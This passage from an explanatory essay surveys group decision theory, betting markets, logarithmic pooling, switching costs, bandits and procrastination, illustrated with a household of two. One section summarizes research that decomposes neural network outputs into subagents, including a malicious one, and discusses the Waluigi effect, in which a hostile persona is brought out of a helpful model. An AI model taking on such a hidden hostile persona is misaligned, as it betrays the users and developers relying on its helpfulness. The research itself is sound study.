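- Dry: 0.10 × Ruth's utility + 0.35 × Tom's utility

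A single Bayesian would use the same utility function in rain and in dry weather, multiplied by its credence in each. The ratio of Ruth's weight to Tom's would then be the same in both, but it is 8 to 3 in rain and 2 to 7 when it's dry. Changing the starting weights multiplies both ratios by the same number, so it can't make them equal. The household can be a single Bayesian only if one person's weight is zero.

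Hylland and Zeckhauser proved an early theorem of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979). They assumed that the group's credences depend only on its members' credences and its utilities only on its members' utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief its members share and that its choices are Pareto optimal. They concluded that the group must take its credences from a single member, whom they call a dictator.

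Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached a similar result without requiring the group to combine beliefs and utilities separately. For two people, the result holds when their credences differ and neither person's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's (Mongin, *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*). Under these conditions, a Bayesian group that prefers whatever both people strictly prefer must copy one person's credences and utilities.

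Even a dictatorship fails if the household must also side with Tom whenever he has a preference and Ruth is indifferent, because a household that copied Ruth would be indifferent too. No Bayesian household can meet this stronger condition.

The theorem doesn't apply if Ruth and Tom want the same things. The household can then average their credences and act on 0.55. For larger groups, the theorem also requires the members to differ enough from one another. The group must take its credences from one person if each member has two options between which everyone else is indifferent, and its utilities from one person if no member's credences are a weighted combination of the others'.

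We can avoid the paradox by letting the household's utility function depend on the weather. The household could have a credence of 0.55 in rain and give Ruth's wishes a weight of 0.73 in rain and 0.22 when it's dry, with the rest going to Tom. Multiplying these weights by the credences gives the two lines above. But the household would make the same choices with a credence of 0.5 if we multiplied its utilities by 1.1 in rain and by 0.9 in dry weather. We therefore can't infer its beliefs from its choices, and Mongin thinks that this gives up Bayesianism too. He also examines theories that let utility depend on the weather but still identify the agent's credences. The impossibility also holds in these theories, but under stronger assumptions.

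Allowing the household to have incomplete preferences helps only a little. Suppose Ruth takes seriously every credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.9, and Tom takes seriously every credence from 0.2 to 0.6. Each prefers one option to another only if it is better on every credence in their range. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group of such people can respect everyone's preferences only if their ranges overlap. Ruth's and Tom's ranges overlap between 0.5 and 0.6.

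Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find some credences in their range more plausible than others. If Ruth finds 0.8 most plausible and Tom 0.3, the overlap between their ranges no longer helps, and the group must ignore one of them. A much smaller difference would have the same effect.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

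All these theorems require the group to respect its members' unanimous preferences. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that it needn't do so when the members agree for different reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. His argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational.

In a standard example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, assigns numbers to the example. Both men value winning at 1, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. Each is 85% sure that he would win, and not fighting is worth 0 to both, so they both want to fight. But they can't both have an 85% chance of winning. If each had a 50% chance, the duel would be worth −2 to the first man and 0.5 to the second. Their agreement therefore gives an outsider little reason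 to approve of the duel.

Gilboa and his co-authors responded in 2004 by weakening the unanimity requirement. As Dietrich explains, they apply it only to choices whose results depend on events to which all the members assign the same probability. The group can then be a single Bayesian without a dictator, and could refuse the duel, provided that it takes weighted averages of both its members' utilities and their credences.

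Parts with the same beliefs can still agree for incompatible reasons if those beliefs are a set of probabilities, according to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025). Suppose Ruth and Tom both consider every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7 and judge each option by the probability that makes it look worst. They can have a dinner worth 1 to each of them, or a gamble that gives Ruth 3 if it rains and Tom 3 if it doesn't. Ruth judges the gamble using a 0.3 probability of rain and Tom using 0.7, so each values it at 0.9 and prefers the dinner. Yet the gamble gives them an average of 1.5 whatever the weather, compared with 1 from the dinner.

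### Weights that move with the evidence

Critch and Russell keep the unanimity requirement and give up the fixed utility function. They consider an agent that acts for two people with different beliefs, who choose its plan before it observes anything. They prove that a plan is efficient only if the agent judges what serves each person by that person's own credences, updated on the evidence, and changes their weights by this rule:

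new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that person gave to what the agent has observed

If Ruth and Tom start with equal weights and it rains, we multiply 0.5 by 0.8 for Ruth and by 0.3 for Tom, which gives 0.40 and 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.73 and 0.27. If it stays dry, the new weights are about 0.22 and 0.78. If it rains three days in a row and each person's credence in rain stays the same, Ruth's weight reaches 0.95. Anyone who gave zero probability to something that happened would lose all their weight permanently.

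If Ruth and Tom share all their beliefs, the rule multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's weighted sum is therefore a special case of the rule.

Critch and Russell's example uses a cake whose colour nobody cares about. The household can use the weather instead of the colour. Suppose Ruth and Tom each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They can share the cake, or agree that Ruth gets all of it if it rains and Tom gets all of it if it doesn't.

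| Plan | Ruth expects | Tom expects | Total they actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Let the weather decide | 24 | 21 | 30 |

Both prefer the plan that depends on the weather. An agent with fixed weights could never follow it, because its choice would be the same whatever the weather. It would give Ruth the whole cake if her weight were above 2/3, give it to Tom if his were, and otherwise share it. In the original example, each person is 90% sure of a different colour, so both expect 27 from the bet.

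The last column of the table shows a loss that the theorem doesn't cover. If we can compare Ruth's points with Tom's, their efficient plan loses the household 10 points whether or not it rains. They choose it only because they disagree about rain, so this is also a case of spurious unanimity. Without that comparison, it's harder to say that the household has lost anything, since one of them always gets 30 points instead of 20.

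The agent is still safe from a Dutch book as long as Ruth and Tom both want more money in the joint account. If its plan included a Dutch book, each of them would expect to do better by refusing all the bets, so the plan wouldn't be efficient.

Critch and Russell also show that an efficient plan is the best plan for an imaginary Bayesian that believes a coin toss has put it either in Ruth's world, where her credences and utilities are the right ones, or in Tom's, where his are. Rain is evidence that it is in Ruth's world, so when it rains, the Bayesian gives more weight to what Ruth wants. An agent that wastes nothing can therefore look like a single Bayesian that is unsure which utility function it should serve. If it had one fixed utility function that ignored the weather, it would have no reason to change its priorities when it rained.

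The result assumes that Ruth and Tom know each other's credences and still disagree. They also have to keep to the plan, even though Tom gets no cake once it has rained and would then rather share it. Critch and Russell were thinking of AI systems that companies or countries might own jointly, and hoped that better terms would make joint ownership more attractive than an arms race. They recognized that the owners would have to uphold the contract even after losing the bets implicit in it.

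### Betting between the parts

Ruth and Tom can produce the same shift by betting with each other. Suppose each has $50 and bets to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy called Kelly betting. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of wealth counts equally and losing everything is infinitely bad. Over many bets, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone with the same beliefs who bets differently.

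If a $1 rain ticket costs m, a Kelly bettor with a credence of p above m spends this fraction of their wealth on tickets:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

Someone whose credence p is below the price m sells tickets and risks (m − p)/m of their wealth. At 55 cents, Ruth spends $27.78 on about 50.5 tickets, and Tom wants to sell exactly that many, risking $22.73. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that the price at which supply meets demand is always the average credence, weighted by wealth. Here it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

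| | Before | After rain | After a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $50 | $72.73 | $22.22 |
| Tom | $50 | $27.27 | $77.78 |

If it rains, each person's wealth is multiplied by their credence in rain divided by the price. This update is Bayes' rule, with each person's share of the money as the probability that their forecasts are the right ones. The new shares match the weights from Critch and Russell's rule.

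A trader finds a single price of 55 cents in this household, although neither Ruth nor Tom has that credence. He can't buy tickets from one and sell them to the other at a higher price. He also can't exploit the overnight change in price. If it rains today, and Ruth and Tom each have the same credence in rain tomorrow as they had in rain today, the price rises to about 66 cents because Ruth now has more of the money. Someone who initially thought Ruth's and Tom's forecasts were equally likely to be right, and then conditionalized on today's rain, would also have a credence of about 66% in rain tomorrow.

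As a forecast, the market price is never much worse than the best bettor's. Beygelzimer and colleagues score each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a lower score is better. Over any number of days and in any weather, the market's total score exceeds any bettor's by at most the negative logarithm of that bettor's starting share of the money. For Ruth or Tom, this is ln 2, or about 0.69. In a simulation with 100 bettors who had random opinions, the price closely followed how often the event had occurred. The bettors never changed their opinions, so the market learned only because money moved to the better forecasters.

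Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that bettors ignore their own effect on the price, which is implausible in a market of two because Ruth could push the price down by asking for fewer tickets. The bettors also learn nothing from the price. If Ruth and Tom were fully rational, and each knew that the other was, they would treat the price as evidence about the weather and have no reason to bet.

The bet protects the household's $100, but after a rainy day Tom has lost nearly half his money and much of his influence on the price. If the true chance of rain was 0.55, both members took a large risk with no expected gain in money. The loss could also affect matters unrelated to the weather. If Tom pays for the wood for his shelves out of his own share, a wet week could leave him unable to build them, however much the household needs them.

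Tom can limit the damage by betting less. If he and Ruth both stake half the Kelly amount, the price stays at 55 cents and rain leaves Tom with $38.64 instead of $27.27. Staking half is the same as Kelly betting with a credence halfway between one's own and the market price. But money then moves more slowly to the better forecaster. When Beygelzimer and colleagues had all 100 bettors stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price remained volatile and depended more on recent results than on older ones.

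### Combining beliefs by multiplication

The market can average credences and still obey Conditionalization because its weights change with the evidence. Averaging with fixed weights violates Conditionalization, as Dietrich's example of the duellists shows. The duellists distinguish three possibilities, and the group gives each man's credences equal weight.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
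|---|---|---|---|
| First man's credence | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's credence | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Suppose they learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. By Conditionalization, the group's credence that the first man is stronger should rise from 0.50 to 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. But the two men's own credences rise to 0.94 and 0.50, which average 0.72. If the group also averages their utilities, it should favour the duel at a credence of 0.83, but at 0.72 it still opposes the duel. Dietrich points out that a group like this can't keep to its plans and is open to Dutch books.

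Logarithmic pooling avoids the problem by multiplying credences instead of adding them. For two members with distributions P₁ and P₂ and weights b₁ and b₂ that add up to 1,

pooled probability of an outcome ∝ P₁(outcome)^b₁ × P₂(outcome)^b₂

The group then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the duellists, this gives a credence of about 0.80 that the first man is stronger, whether the group pools before or after learning about the weapon. Dietrich proves that if a group's preferences change smoothly with its members' preferences, the group can be fully Bayesian only if it adds utilities and pools credences in this way. He assumes at least three possible states of the world, and requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on every probability.

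Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply logarithmic pooling to the parts of a neural network. They treat a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word of a text. The subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They chose this measure because training rewards language models for giving high log-probabilities to real text. Many networks add up scores in their last layer and then turn the totals into probabilities, which has the same effect as logarithmic pooling.

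On their criterion, a member benefits from joining a group if its average welfare is higher when outcomes follow the pooled distribution than when they follow its own. Suppose two parts of an agent choose dinner at random with these probabilities:

| | Pizza | Curry | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Second part | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Pool with equal weights | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

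The first part gets soup more often than it would alone and curry less often, but it also gets pizza more often. Its average welfare rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, and so does the second part's.

Lee and colleagues prove that a group can benefit every member in this way only if there are at least three outcomes. A member's gain equals

entropy of its own distribution − entropy of the pool − divergence between the two

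Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the divergence is never negative, so every member can gain only if the pooled distribution is less spread out than each member's own. With two outcomes this is impossible, because the pooled probability lies between the members' probabilities. For example, Ruth's 0.8 and Tom's 0.3 pool to about 0.57, which is closer to 0.5 than either. Ordinary averaging fails with any number of outcomes, because an average of distributions is at least as spread out as the least spread-out of them.

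This criterion oddly compares the pool with a member that chooses at random. If the first part could have pizza every time, its welfare would be −0.105, well above what it gets from the pool. Its gain from pooling therefore comes from choices that are less random, and needn't involve any bargain with the second part. The criterion also equates what a subagent predicts with what it wants. This may suit a system that acts by sampling from its own predictions, but Ruth can have a credence of 0.8 in rain without wanting it to rain.

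Lee and colleagues show that even with three or more outcomes, some sets of subagents can't all benefit, whatever their weights. When a subagent benefits from joining a group, the smaller subagents within that subagent may lose. For example, the part of an agent that represents its wish to sleep might do badly in a group that benefits the agent as a whole.

They also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents. For example, a credence of 0.5 is the pool of 0.8 and 0.2, and also of 0.9 and 0.1. We can choose some of the subagents in advance, as long as we can add at least two more to balance them. We can therefore decompose a harmless model's outputs into subagents that include a malicious one. Like the pizza eater's imaginary committee, this decomposition isn't evidence that the parts are real.

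The theory has a more specific implication for the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful makes a hostile persona easier to bring out. If developers increase the weight of a helpful component while keeping the model's overall outputs almost the same, then to cancel the increase, either other components that favour helpfulness must lose weight or a component that opposes it must gain weight. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for small changes, bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it can reduce bad outputs more than strengthening the helpful one alone.

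The first of these results applies only when the outputs barely change, which may not be the case when training is meant to change a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that a persona in their model corresponds to a particular circuit in a trained network. To find such a circuit, researchers would need evidence from inside the network, for example that suppressing a candidate circuit changes the outputs as the decomposition predicts.

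## Models of switching: parts that take turns in control

The contracts and bets between Ruth and Tom gave both a say in every decision. Parts can also take turns, with one in full control until another replaces it. Suppose Ruth's bicycle and Tom's shelves each need ten hours at the workbench, and clearing the bench for the other person now takes half an hour.

| Schedule | Bicycle ready after | Shelves ready after |
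|---|---|---|
| One job, then the other | 10 hours | 20.5 hours |
| Hourly turns | 28 hours | 29.5 hours |
| Hourly turns, if clearing took no time | 19 hours | 20 hours |

Hourly turns delay the bicycle by 18 hours. Ruth and Tom spend nine of those hours clearing the bench, which they do 18 times before she finishes the bicycle. Tom spends the other nine on his shelves, and that part of the delay would remain even if clearing were instant. The shelves are nine hours late, entirely because of the extra clearing.

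Alternation itself does harm here because a half-built bicycle is useless. If Ruth were mending punctures, each tube would be useful as soon as she patched it, and the household would lose only the clearing time by taking hourly turns.

### When a switch is worth its cost

Suppose Ruth has the bench to herself. Her present job earns a dollars an hour, another job would earn b, and she has H hours left. Changing jobs costs c dollars. Staying earns aH and switching earns bH − c, so she should switch only if

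(b − a) × H > c

Switching is worthwhile only if the gain per hour times the hours left exceeds the cost of switching. If clearing the bench loses her $5 of work and she has four hours left, the new job must pay over $1.25 an hour more than the old one. With one hour left, it must pay over $5 an hour more.

Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, derive a matching rule for an agent with no end date that values each period's income at a fraction p of the previous period's. Staying at income a is worth a/(1 − p), and switching to income b at cost c is worth b/(1 − p) − c, so the agent should switch only if b − a exceeds c(1 − p). If p is 0.9, the agent should act as if it had ten periods left.

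A sensible agent will therefore persist with what it is doing. If mending pays $20 an hour and shelf-building pays $21, Ruth keeps mending for the whole four hours. If the rates were reversed and she had started on shelves, she would keep building shelves. In both cases she is trying to earn as much as possible after changeover costs, though she may seem inconsistent, like the traveller whose preferences depended on where he had come from.

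The formula should count only the hours for which the advantage will last. If the better rate ends in an hour, Ruth should use one hour even if she has four. Needs such as hunger fade as an animal attends to them, so when one need is only slightly stronger than another, the difference soon disappears and is rarely worth a long walk.

### Parts that take over too readily

Suppose an animal can reduce its hunger or its thirst by one unit a minute, and the food is two minutes' walk from the water. It goes to drink when its thirst exceeds its hunger by one unit, and to eat when its hunger exceeds its thirst by one unit. It therefore drinks for two minutes, walks for two, eats for two and walks back, spending half its time walking. If it switched only when the difference reached four units, each visit would last eight minutes and it would spend a fifth of its time walking. If it switched as soon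 as the other need became stronger, the visits would shrink to almost nothing and it would walk back and forth until it collapsed. Biologists call this behaviour dithering.

Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, explain that always serving the stronger need is optimal when switching is free. They score an animal by adding the squares of its remaining needs when something interrupts it, so one large need is worse than two moderate ones. Suppose the animal above starts at the food with both needs at 10, and a predator interrupts it after ten minutes:

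| Behaviour | Hunger left | Thirst left | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves both equally, with free switching | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Eats, walks once, then drinks | 6 | 6 | 72 |
| Only eats | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Switches whenever the other need leads by one unit | 7 | 8 | 113 |

The dithering animal does worse than one that never drinks at all.

Biologists have proposed several mechanisms that would prevent this. In Ludlow's 1976 model, the current activity suppresses all the others until one of them becomes strong enough to break through. In Houston and Sumida's 1985 model, eating temporarily boosts the motivation to eat, so an animal that has started a meal tends to continue it. Marshall and colleagues add cross-inhibition to this second model, which means that each motivation suppresses the other. If x₁ is the animal's hunger, v₁ its motivation to eat and v₂ its motivation to drink, then

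change in v₁ = c₁ × (change in x₁) + r × (x₁ − v₁) − k × v₂

The r term pulls the motivation back towards the actual need, and k is the strength of the cross-inhibition. Setting c₁ below 1 produces Houston and Sumida's boost.

Marshall and colleagues simulated this animal with walking times and interruption rates that each varied tenfold. The lowest penalties always occurred when k was greater than r. A small lead then grows, because the stronger motivation suppresses its rival more than the rival suppresses it, and the animal stays longer at each place. The benefit was fairly modest, as the gap between the best and worst settings averaged just over 12%. Settings with k greater than r came within 3% of the best penalty. Marshall and colleagues compared only versions of this mechanism, so a different rule might do better.

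Mice don't seem to alternate rapidly between eating and drinking even when switching takes very little effort. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) repeatedly let hungry and thirsty mice choose between two spouts within easy reach, one for liquid food and one for water. The mice made long runs of the same choice and then switched suddenly, whereas they would soon have alternated regularly if the stronger need always won. When their needs were about equal, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than their needs did.

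Richman and colleagues model the mouse's goal as a point drifting at random over a landscape whose shape depends on hunger and thirst. The point tends to stay in one goal's region until a random push moves it into the other's. In this model, the mouse has a single changing state rather than separate hunger and thirst parts competing for control. The recordings offer some support for this, since about 20% of the neurons in each session carried information about the next choice before that choice was available, and these neurons were spread widely across the brain.

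### Trying out uncertain options

Ruth knew what each job paid, but an agent often has to try an option to find out how good it is. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, and they call each option an arm.

In 1974, Gittins and Jones proved that an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate can choose optimally by scoring each arm separately and always playing the one with the highest score, provided that switching is free and unused arms don't change. An arm's score, now called its Gittins index, is the smallest one-off payment that would persuade the agent to give up the arm for good. An agent could therefore have a separate part for each arm, let each part bid using only information about its own arm, and still choose optimally.

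Banks and Sundaram proved that once switching between arms carries a penalty, no scoring rule is always optimal, even one that can score an arm differently when the agent is already using it.

Their counterexample becomes easier to follow with rounder numbers. Suppose changing jobs costs Ruth $40, and each month there is a 50% chance that all work ends for good. She might have any of these jobs:

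- The long shot pays $18 in its first month. It then has an 18% chance of paying $100 every month and otherwise pays nothing.
- The even bet pays $50 in its first month. It then has a 50% chance of paying $100 every month and otherwise pays nothing.
- Two steady jobs pay $32 and $52 a month.

| Present job | Alternative | Expected total if she stays for now | Expected total if she switches now |
|---|---|---|---|
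| Long shot | Even bet | $60.60 | $60.00 |
| Steady $32 | Even bet | $64.00 | $66.00 |
| Steady $32 | Steady $52 | $64.00 | $64.00 |
| Long shot | Steady $52 | $62.24 | $64.00 |

In the first row Ruth should stay, so the long shot, when she already has it, must score higher than the even bet. The even bet must score higher than her present $32 job, which must tie with the $52 job. But in the last row the $52 job must score higher than the long shot, so the long shot would have to score higher than itself.

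The even bet is more attractive from the $32 job because Ruth could return to the job if the bet failed. She would expect to gain $24 even after paying another $40 to switch back. She would never pay $40 to return to the long shot, which is worth only $36. Ruth chooses the larger expected total in every row, so this circle isn't a money pump. But it does mean that parts bidding separately for control can't always find the agent's best choice, because the right bid for one option depends on the others.

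In 1996, Asawa and Teneketzis proposed giving each option two scores, one for continuing with it and one for switching to it. According to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits*, these scores only partly characterize the best policies.

A separate line of research asks how much an agent must lose while it learns. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, consider an opponent that decides in advance how much each option will lose in every round, between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is its total loss, including one unit for every switch, minus the total loss of the best single option. Over T rounds, with a fixed number of options and ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest regret an agent can guarantee grows as follows:

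| What the agent sees | Free switching | Costly switching |
|---|---|---|
| The result of every option | √T | √T |
| Only the result of the option it chose | √T | T^(2/3) |

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. An agent can achieve the larger figure by dividing the rounds into blocks of length B and sticking to one option within each block. It then incurs a loss for at most T/B switches, but its slower learning adds regret of about √(TB). Both quantities are 10,000 when B is the cube root of T, which here is 100 rounds.

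To show that no agent can do much better, Dekel and colleagues construct losses that wander up and down together for all the options, with one option always very slightly better. An agent that sees a low loss can't tell whether it has found the better option or whether all the losses have fallen. It learns mainly by comparing losses from before and after a switch, and each switch adds to its total loss. If it could see every option's loss, it would notice the difference without switching.

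In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, Gan (2026) has since found the exact rate of growth, which is lower than T^(2/3) by a factor of about (log T)^(2/3). Gan's method does slightly better than keeping to one option throughout each block. It makes up to four switches at random times within each block and gives extra weight to the results nearest a switch.

These are worst-case results, and most environments are less hostile than Dekel's opponent. But they apply even to an agent with a single aim and no internal disagreement, so an agent may need to switch often just to find out what works. The danger is in ignoring the losses from switching. Dekel and colleagues prove that if a method achieves √T regret when switching carries no penalty, an opponent can force it to switch in a large share of the rounds, again ignoring logarithms.

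### Successive selves

A person's earlier and later selves also take turns in control. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) study a planner with present bias, who counts immediate costs in full but multiplies all later costs by a number β below 1. They represent a task as a network of points joined by steps, and each step has a cost. At every point, the planner picks the route that seems to have the lowest total cost, takes one step and then chooses again. The planner is naive, meaning he expects to follow his current plan to the end.

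In their main example β is 1/2. Suppose the routes are three ways for Tom to build his shelves, with costs in hours:

| Method | Hours for each step | True total | How it seems at the start | How it seems after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare thoroughly | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| Work steadily | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Leave the hard part until last | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

Tom decides to work steadily. After eight hours, he can still leave the hard part until last. This now seems easier, so he changes his plan, although he has learned nothing new and the work hasn't changed. He spends 26 hours on a job he could have done in 20.

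It is less clear that Tom has lost anything by his own standards. When he started, thorough preparation seemed worse to him than the route he ended up taking. He would have chosen thorough preparation only if he had decided the evening before, when all the work was still in the future. When he started, he would have preferred working steadily to what happened, but later he preferred to put off the hard part.

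Other cases of procrastination harm every self. Kleinberg and Oren build on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off sending a parcel every day for months. Suppose sending it takes 10 units of effort and each day's delay costs 1. If β is 1/2, present costs count double relative to later ones, so sending the parcel today seems to cost 20 and sending it tomorrow seems to cost 11. The sender makes the same comparison every day and waits until the last possible day, by which time the small daily costs have added up.

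The loss can grow much faster if the job itself becomes more expensive. Suppose Ruth has a leak that costs $10 to repair today, and the price rises by half each day. Tomorrow's $15 seems like $7.50, so she waits. The next day, the $22.50 she would pay a day later seems like $11.25, which is less than $15, so she waits again. She pays about $577 if she can put the repair off for ten days and about $33,000 if she can put it off for twenty. In general, if the price multiplies by μ each day and μ is less than 1/β, a planner who can wait n days pays μⁿ times the original price.

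By not repairing the leak on the first day, Ruth missed a gain that all her selves wanted, as in the pepperoni pizza example. Her first self would have paid $10 to avoid a later bill that seems like $288 even after she halves it, and her later selves would have paid nothing.

Kleinberg and Oren prove that if the ratio of the planner's cost to the lowest possible cost grows exponentially with the number of points in the network, the network must contain a large version of Akerlof's problem, with a long chain of postponements and a way to finish from each one. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) gives a tight bound on the ratio for networks without this structure, confirming Kleinberg and Oren's conjecture that the structure is the worst case.

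The bias also has to be persistent. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, 2016) lets the bias vary at random from day to day and derives conditions under which the worst-case ratio is exponential or constant. If Ruth has a 50% chance each day of being free of bias, and calls the plumber at once when she is, her expected bill stays below $20 however long she could wait. If the chance is only 25%, it grows exponentially with the number of days she can wait.

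Foresight would help Ruth even if her bias never varied. She is willing to wait one day, because $15 seems like $7.50 to her, but not two, because $22.50 seems like $11.25. If she knew she would put off the repair again tomorrow, she would call the plumber today. So if she correctly predicted all her later choices, she would wait one day at most. Tom, by contrast, foresaw his response to the west wind and still couldn't avoid a loss, because the trader could come back in the morning.

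Removing an option can also help. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must complete two projects during a three-week course. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one project takes 4 and a week with both takes 9. Completing the course is worth 16, but she halves this because the reward comes later. She first plans to do one project in each of the last two weeks. In the second week, leaving both until the third seems easier. In the third week, the 9 units of effort seem to outweigh a reward of 8, so she drops out with nothing to show for the first two weeks. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes the course.

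### Parts that block a change

Sometimes a part keeps an agent from switching at all. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala describes a default planner, which looks for the best action and carries it out, and protectors, which override the planner when a plan resembles something that once turned out badly. The idea of protectors comes from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. In the bidding model, a protector's bids carry extra weight because the agent puts a high value on avoiding disasters.

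Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. He developed a protector that makes him agree to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, but refusing still feels dangerous, so a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask for something. When this isn't enough, a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Each later protector works around the damage the previous one did, because the planner has no direct access to what the protectors are trying to prevent.

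Sotala argues that when someone like Eric feels irrational for not following a better plan, the plan may look better only to some of his parts. If the protector is right about the danger, blocking the plan is better for Eric as a whole. Sotala explains stubborn habits similarly. The old habit has often brought rewards, while the benefits of the new one may be distant or uncertain. For example, looking at a phone when bored is usually worse than letting the mind wander, but occasionally it is much better.

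Sotala also quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who once kept himself working by imagining that a rival was about to solve the same problem. Minsky describes this as Work using Anger to stop Sleep. He says Work can't simply turn Sleep off because people would soon wear out their bodies if it could. On this view, some of the conflict between parts protects against any one of them taking over completely.

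The account can explain almost any failure to change, which is a weakness. Whether a block helps Eric or harms him, it can be attributed to a protector, either one that is doing its job or one that has gone wrong. To tell which, we would need to know whether the danger still exists. If Eric no longer lives with the people who punished him for disagreeing, the first block harms him a great deal and protects him from very little. Sotala expects protectors to relax when someone re-examines the memories behind them and finds that the danger has passed. A therapist could at least check this.

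A block works much like a switching cost, since the agent will adopt a new plan only if it expects a larger gain. The right size of that gain depends on how often new plans are mistakes and how bad those mistakes are.

### Persistence, reversal and exploitation

An agent that refuses small improvements because moving is costly can have a single utility function, as long as the function counts that cost. Ruth's did when she kept mending bicycles for $20 an hour. No trader can use this persistence to lead her in a circle. If nothing else changes and she switches only when the gain is larger than the cost, each switch takes her to something she values more than what she had, so she can't end up back where she started.

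She may still have good reason to switch back and forth if something changes. The couple who stopped painting the fence when it clouded over would be right to go outside again when the sky cleared. Learning counts as a change too, so Ruth can sensibly try the even bet and return to her steady job if it fails.

Repeated reversals are different when nothing has changed except which part is in control. Suppose Ruth and Tom have four hours at the workbench, clearing it takes 15 minutes again, and whichever of them isn't in control takes over as soon as the other has finished clearing. They clear the bench 16 times and do no work. Every half hour, the bench is back in the same state and they have half an hour less to work. A utility function that counts only the work done and the time spent can't explain this, because it would rank leaving the bench alone above clearing it twice. We could invent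 a function that also valued the changeovers, but we could fit any behaviour that way.

Like the family with the cyclic majority, the household loses resources each time it returns to where it started. The travel agent kept the family's fees, but nobody receives the household's lost half hour, so no one has a reason to seek the household out or make its problem worse. Ruth and Tom can still waste the whole day without a trader.

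The dithering animal falls between these cases. It makes some progress on each visit, so it never returns to the same state, and a utility function that ignored the resources used in walking would produce the same behaviour. On that account, the animal's mistake is to ignore a real loss. But as the visits become shorter, it makes less progress between walks, and in the limit it returns to the water just as hungry and thirsty as before, with less time left to eat and drink.

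## Experiments and field records: what people and animals lose

Clearing Ruth and Tom's workbench takes time because someone has to move the tools, but people also lose time when they change tasks without moving anything. In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (Rogers and Monsell, 1995), participants saw pairs of characters and had to say either whether a digit was even or odd, or whether a letter was a vowel or a consonant. The task changed on every second trial in five experiments and on every fourth trial in a sixth, so participants always knew when it would change.

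Participants did worse immediately after switching tasks. A longer pause before the next trial helped, up to about 0.6 seconds, so they could evidently prepare to some extent. But even after a 1.2-second pause, their first answer on the new task was still much slower than later ones. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can complete only part of the mental change in advance.

This loss is friction, because the participants changed tasks on the experimenters' instructions, nobody traded with them, and they had no better plan available. Not everyone agrees that the extra time is spent changing over. Dreisbach, Goschke and Haider (2007) point out that people may instead be quicker when they repeat a task. The measured gap would be the same, but the remedy might differ. Practice could shorten a changeover, but if the gap comes from repetition, people can get the faster times only by repeating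 tasks.

### Judges with too many open cases

Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2010), in *Don't Spread Yourself Too Thin*, studied Italian judges who worked on many trials at once, each of which can take years. Comparing judges who have many open trials with those who have few would be misleading, because the judges with many may have been given harder cases, or may have many open because they are slow to finish them.

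Two court rules helped to separate the effect of working on many cases at once from the effect of workload. A lottery assigns cases to judges, and a judge must hold the first hearing within 60 days of filing. Suppose two judges each receive 120 similar cases in a year. One draws ten a month, while the other draws 60 in January and has to open them all by the end of March, even if she would rather finish some first. Coviello and colleagues found that judges who by chance had to work on more cases at once took longer to complete similar portfolios.

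In *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (2014), the same three economists present a theoretical model of a worker who receives projects one after another. If she works on too many at once, she finishes fewer per month and each takes longer. They suggest she may do this because clients or coworkers each press her to work on their own project first. These clients and coworkers resemble parts competing for control of an agent, in that each gains by getting attention early, but they may all wait longer if they all succeed.

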